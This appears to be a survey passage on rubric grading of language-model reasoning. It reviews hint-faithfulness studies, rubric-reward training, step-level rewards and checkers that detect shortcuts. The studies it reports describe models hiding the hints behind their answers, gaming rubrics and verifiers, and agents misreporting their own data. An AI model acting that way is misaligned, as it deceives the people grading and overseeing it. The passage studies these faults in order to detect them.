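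A sound solution is weaker evidence that a model derived its answer if the model can also justify answers it recalled. Suppose a model derives 60% of its right answers and recalls the other 40%, and writes sound solutions for 90% of the derived answers and 70% of the recalled ones. Out of 100 right answers, 54 derived ones and 28 recalled ones would have sound solutions. Given a sound solution, the chance that the model derived the answer is therefore 54/82, or about 66%, only slightly above the original 60%. If the model learned to write sound solutions for 90% of its recalled answers too, the chance would be 60% whether or not the solution was sound.

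In Mang and colleagues' direct-answer test, a small model often had the right answer among its candidates without any working, so this possibility is realistic. Sometimes the response itself suggests that the answer came from elsewhere. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *AutoRubric* (unrelated to the similarly named Autorubric), counted right answers that contradict the working above them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, answered 49.0% of questions correctly on average across five benchmarks. The figure fell to 45.2% when right answers counted only if the working supported them, so about 8% of the model's right answers conflicted with its own reasoning. A careful grader can catch these contradictions, but not the cases in which the model makes the working fit the answer.

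### Hints that models use and do not mention

Researchers can't usually see what caused a model's answer, but they can plant a cause and check whether the model's explanation includes it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the researchers arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. When the planted cause pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

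In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models that reason at length before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

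A grader who reads the reasoning could still catch many of these cases if the hint is wrong, since an argument for a wrong answer must contain an error or a gap. Correct hints are harder for rubric grading to handle, because the model can support the hinted answer with a valid argument. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The low rate for helpful hints shows unfaithfulness only where the model relied on the hint, because a model that solved the puzzle by itself had nothing to acknowledge. But it suggests that models disclose outside help least often when a rubric is least able to detect it.

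Results also vary between models and kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* reports a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without extended reasoning. That comparison used only one kind of hint, a suggested answer in the prompt that may sway the model.

These experiments are weaker evidence about long derivations. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, but few models can carry out a forty-line calculation that way. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate results, the model probably relies heavily on the steps it writes. The evaluation organisation METR argued in a 2025 post, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), that written reasoning may be highly informative even if it is unfaithful by such tests. The hint experiments show that sound-looking reasoning can omit the cause of an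 answer, but their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in olympiad proofs.

### When the written argument is what the reader wants

Faithfulness may not matter for a proof. Mathematicians often guess a result from examples, prove it by another route and publish only the proof. A referee checks whether the conclusion follows, and a valid proof remains valid even if its author knew the conclusion beforehand. Likewise, if someone wants to know whether a theorem is true, a sound proof from a model settles the question however the model found it.

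This is a good reply when the score is for a single piece of work. It is also partly right when the score is used to measure ability, because writing a correct derivation for a known answer can take most of the skill that the problem tests. A student who looks up the answer in the back of the book and then works out why it is right has still learned to solve the problem.

The reply is much weaker when someone uses the score to predict how the model will do on other problems. A model that needs the answer to find the derivation will do worse on problems whose answers it has never seen. A model that recalls the whole derivation may have no relevant skill.

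Unlike a proof, a report usually describes what its author did. If a model writes that it ran a simulation five times and discarded no results, a grader needs the log or the data to check that claim, however well the report argues for its conclusion. People who read a model's reasoning to learn why it took an action also need the reasoning to be faithful, because a good justification for the action may not be why the model acted.

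### Training a model with a rubric as its reward

Training a model to get high scores can make those scores a less reliable sign of sound reasoning. Even if high-scoring solutions were usually sound before training, the model will afterward produce more of whatever raised the score, which could be sound reasoning or only the appearance of it. A grader validated on the earlier solutions may therefore be wrong more often about the new ones.

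Mang and colleagues tested whether a rubric could reduce false positives in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem and used it to score sample responses from 0 to 10. The team then trained a version of Qwen3-4B, called the Rubric Reward Model, to predict those scores. They trained two more copies of Qwen3-4B to solve about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding one for correct final answers and the other according to the Rubric Reward Model's scores.

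In the table, "verified" solutions are those with the right answer that Gemini judged sound. The last two rows come from human annotators, who read four responses per question from each model.

| Result | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with a verified solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
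| Miracle Steps, as classified with Gemini | 175 | 50 |
| Right answers in the human check | 403 | 457 |
| Right answers that people judged unsound | 152 | 153 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 62.6% is about 11 problems. Miracle Steps, where the right answer follows working that doesn't lead to it, fell by 71%.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the Rubric Reward Model, and then judged the results, so the verifier was not independent of the reward. If Gemini consistently overlooked some kind of gap, the reward would not have discouraged it, and Gemini would also have missed it when judging the results.

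The human check gives some protection against this. Gemini agreed with the annotators on 88.4% of the rubric-trained model's right answers and 87.9% of the other model's, so it showed no sign of favouring the model trained on its own standards. Among solutions the annotators had judged unsound, it accepted 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other. However, the annotators could consult language models, so their judgments may not have been fully independent either.

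Gemini's errors on single solutions could still distort the AIME result. Across both models, Gemini accepted about 3% of the solutions that people rejected. If a problem had 50 unsound solutions with the right answer, and Gemini's errors were independent, it would have a 78% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The verified figures for both models may therefore be too high. These errors probably don't explain the difference between the models, since Gemini was if anything stricter with the rubric-trained one.

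The human labels support a more modest conclusion than the abstract's headline figures do. The rubric-trained model gave 54 more right answers, and the number with sound reasoning rose from 251 to 304, which is a real improvement. But the number with unsound reasoning hardly changed, and its share of right answers fell only from 38% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the rubric-trained model gives a right answer, there is still about a one-in-three chance that people would find its reasoning unsound.

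The kinds of fault did change. Besides the drop in Miracle Steps, skipped conditions, such as an unchecked division, fell from 232 to 113, while errors that don't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. In the problem about undoing a transformation six times, which the other model got right by luck, the rubric-trained model derived the answer correctly and then miscalculated one coordinate while checking its work. Both solutions count as false positives, but the rubric-trained model's is much better.

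These counts probably exaggerate the improvement, because they leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Mang and colleagues reason that a rubric reward can't correct faults it doesn't detect. But the rubric-trained model probably earned full marks more often, so the exclusion may have removed more of its faults. Solutions with full marks can still have faults, since 17.6% of the responses that got 10 out of 10 from the Rubric Reward Model were false positives.

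### Rewards for single steps

One score for a whole response rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% as correct in solutions with the wrong answer.

Their method has a model grader assign each criterion to the step it concerns. For each problem, the solver makes several attempts, and the method compares the rubric points for step k across them. If d is the points that one attempt earned at that step, the reward for the text of the step is

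(r − r̄)/σ_r + (d − d̄)/σ_d,

where r is the reward for the final answer (with a small part for correct formatting), bars are averages over the attempts, and σ is a standard deviation.

Suppose two of four attempts reach the right answer, and step 2 is right in one of those two and in one of the other two. The answer term and the step 2 term are then each +1 or −1. A good step 2 in an attempt with a wrong answer gets −1 + 1 = 0, and a bad step 2 in an attempt with a right answer gets +1 − 1 = 0. A reward for the answer alone would give these steps −1 and +1, respectively.

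On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% accuracy with this method and 69.0% when the rubric gave one score to the whole response. The paper also reports that the "Faithful Reasoning Rate" on AIME 2025 rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. This is the share of all solutions that had the right answer and in which a model judged every written step correct. The name is misleading because the rate measures whether the steps are sound, not whether the answer depended on them. A model that recalled an answer and wrote a perfect derivation would count as faithful.

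The samples are also small. The two rates are 10 of 29 solutions and 14 of 30, and the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 13 points. Xie and colleagues emphasise that all 14 right answers from their model had entirely correct steps. But a model with a faulty step in 15% of its right answers would still produce 14 right answers with no faulty steps about 10% of the time. The untrained model's right answers also had no faulty steps, although there were only four.

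The grader can also reward the wrong step. It agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time on whether a solution met a criterion, but only 80.7% of the time on which step the criterion belonged to.

### Meeting the criteria without better work

Xie and colleagues describe one way rubric rewards may go wrong. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-8B's average number of self-correction phrases per response from 0.9 to 25.4. Many responses repeatedly returned to the same calculation, and some ran out of space before giving an answer. They argue that the model learned to display checking and revising because the rubric score rewards visible effort.

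The published comparison doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. By the paper's definition, 56.8% of the untrained model's responses looped, apparently by repeating headings or paragraphs, compared with 48.1% after rubric training. Rubric training seems to have changed the form of the repetition more than its frequency. Training on final answers alone might also have increased self-correction, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained that way.

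Step-by-step rewards reduced looping to 26.5% of responses and self-correction to 14.8 phrases. Xie and colleagues' formula keeps the answer reward and the rubric reward as separate terms but still adds them, so a step that meets a criterion only in its wording will get a higher reward than one that doesn't, if the grader accepts it. They therefore overstate the effect of the separation when they argue that it removes the incentive to exploit the rubric.

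AutoRubric has a related weakness. Jia and colleagues built each rubric from steps that recurred across several of the model's solutions that reached the right answer, reasoning that such steps are likely to be essential. This method doesn't need people to write the rubrics, and it produced them for about 26,000 of 39,000 training problems. But a step can recur without being essential. If the model usually makes the same unsupported assumption on its way to the right answer, the rubric may list that assumption as a checkpoint and reward it.

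### Training on altered rubrics

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) test more directly what a model learns from a rubric. Their method, RuscaRL, shows the solver some of the criteria early in training and gradually withdraws them, while the reward always comes from the full rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions from HealthBench with the original criteria and with several damaged versions.

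The first two tests in the table grade open-ended medical answers. MedQA uses multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Original | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 49.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 48.1 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| High and low points swapped | 11.9 | 45.7 | 62.1 |
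| Rewards and penalties reversed | 8.2 | 42.8 | 61.5 |

The rubric strongly affected how the model answered open questions. Reversing it pushed the HealthBench score well below the untrained model's, so extra training alone does not explain the gain with the original rubric. But the MedQA score stayed within two points of its starting value in every case. The 33-point gain on HealthBench therefore seems to reflect a change in what the model includes in an answer much more than a gain in medical knowledge.

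Some of that change is likely to be useful. A model can give better advice by asking about symptoms or recommending urgent care, and a multiple-choice exam would not detect this. The 17-point gain on LLMEval-Med, a separate benchmark, suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy HealthBench. But neither that gain nor the one on HealthBench shows better reasoning about what is wrong with a patient. The method should also look best on HealthBench, because the training and test questions came from the same collection and had the same kind of rubric.

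Training with half of the criteria removed still produced about three-quarters of the HealthBench gain. The model must have improved on many criteria that were not part of its reward. This could be because good answers tend to share several qualities, or because the model learned a general style that graders score highly.

The same paper gives evidence that a grader's agreement with experts doesn't show how well it will work as a source of rewards. Zhou and colleagues compared graders on 940 criteria that experts had marked, and Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B both had a kappa of 0.74. But a model trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the grader scored 48.9 on HealthBench, while one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.6. Some of the gap may be ordinary variation between training runs. The graders may also have made different mistakes, and one grader's mistakes may have been easier for the model in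 training to exploit.

### Restating the task

A check that ignores the reasoning text can avoid some of these problems. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic tasks in which a model sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones travel east. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to list the trains that go east, here just train0.

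An ordinary checker applies the answer to the original trains and accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of train names. The team's second checker gives every train and car a new name but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule still works, but the list fails because no train is now named train0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second. The test doesn't require a new answer from the model or access to its reasoning.

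On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 shortcut answers and GPT-5 Nano gave 368. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 Nano found a rule that survived renaming in 3% of cases, but the ordinary checker would have accepted its answers in about 77%.

Some shortcuts were easy to see because the model listed the trains. Others had the form of a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars, and a grader that looked only for the structure of a general rule might give them credit. GPT-5 Mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Its genuine success rate also rose with more reasoning.

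Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training with automatically checked rewards, because models without such training gave none. This comparison is only suggestive, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained all of its models, and two Olmo 3 models with this kind of training also gave no shortcuts. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, the scores on the original and renamed tasks separated after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

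This comparison covers one pair of training runs on one kind of task, but it shows that training against a flawed checker can lead a model to use a shortcut, and that fixing the flaw can remove the incentive. Rubric designers could similarly test whether a response keeps its points after a change that should not affect its score.

### Changing the conditions

Scientific claims often need a different check, because an explanation may fit one set of conditions and fail under another. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, presented at an ICML workshop, Eulig (2026) asked AI agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons. The agents ran a simulation in which both particles pass a detector and produce light. They had to find a pattern in the photons' arrival times and explain it.

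Three of the five agents with the most open-ended instructions measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, that share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light.

Their own data contradicted this. Within a nanosecond of the first photon, 37% of the light from muons had arrived, compared with 17% for electrons. The agents' measure was higher for electrons because electron events contain many more photons, including a few very late ones that stretch the event's duration. At 25 metres, the share of light arriving in the first nanosecond was 51% for both particles. A reader who saw only the result at 10 metres would find a clear separation with a sensible explanation.

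Eulig found a correct-looking result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two other models. The conference abstract gives 4 of 8 for the other models. The difference may be a run that the full paper classes as an ordinary failure because its result did not hold up when repeated.

These explanations were wrong about the physics, but they may have been faithful. The agents may have chosen their measure because they believed that electrons produce the sharper burst. A model can therefore accurately report a bad argument that it used, or write a sound one that it didn't use.

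An agent that was honest at one point in a run could also be inaccurate later. In another version of the task, Eulig gave five agents a false claim about the early light, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its table showed a spread of 6.73. This agent would have earned full credit on a rubric criterion for rejecting the false claim.

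Eulig proposes testing an agent's claim under one new condition, such as a greater distance. This exposes claims that are too general. For the remaining cases, a second check recalculates the result with a measure that is already known to work. Together, the two checks flagged all seven wrong explanations. The recalculation is useful for a benchmark but impossible in a real discovery, where nobody yet knows the right measure. The checks also need testing on new runs, since Eulig developed them on the same 28.

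Renaming takes less work than changing the conditions, because a program can do it without a new experiment, but it works only if the new names leave the correct answer unchanged. For an ordinary mathematics problem, a tester would usually have to change the numbers and ask again. Recalling that 17 × 24 is 408 would not give a model the answer to 17 × 26. Failure on one variant could still be an ordinary slip, so the tester would need several variants of similar difficulty. A model could also pass them all by applying a memorised general method without following the steps in its written solution. Its score would then predict its performance on similar problems well, even though its written solution was unfaithful.
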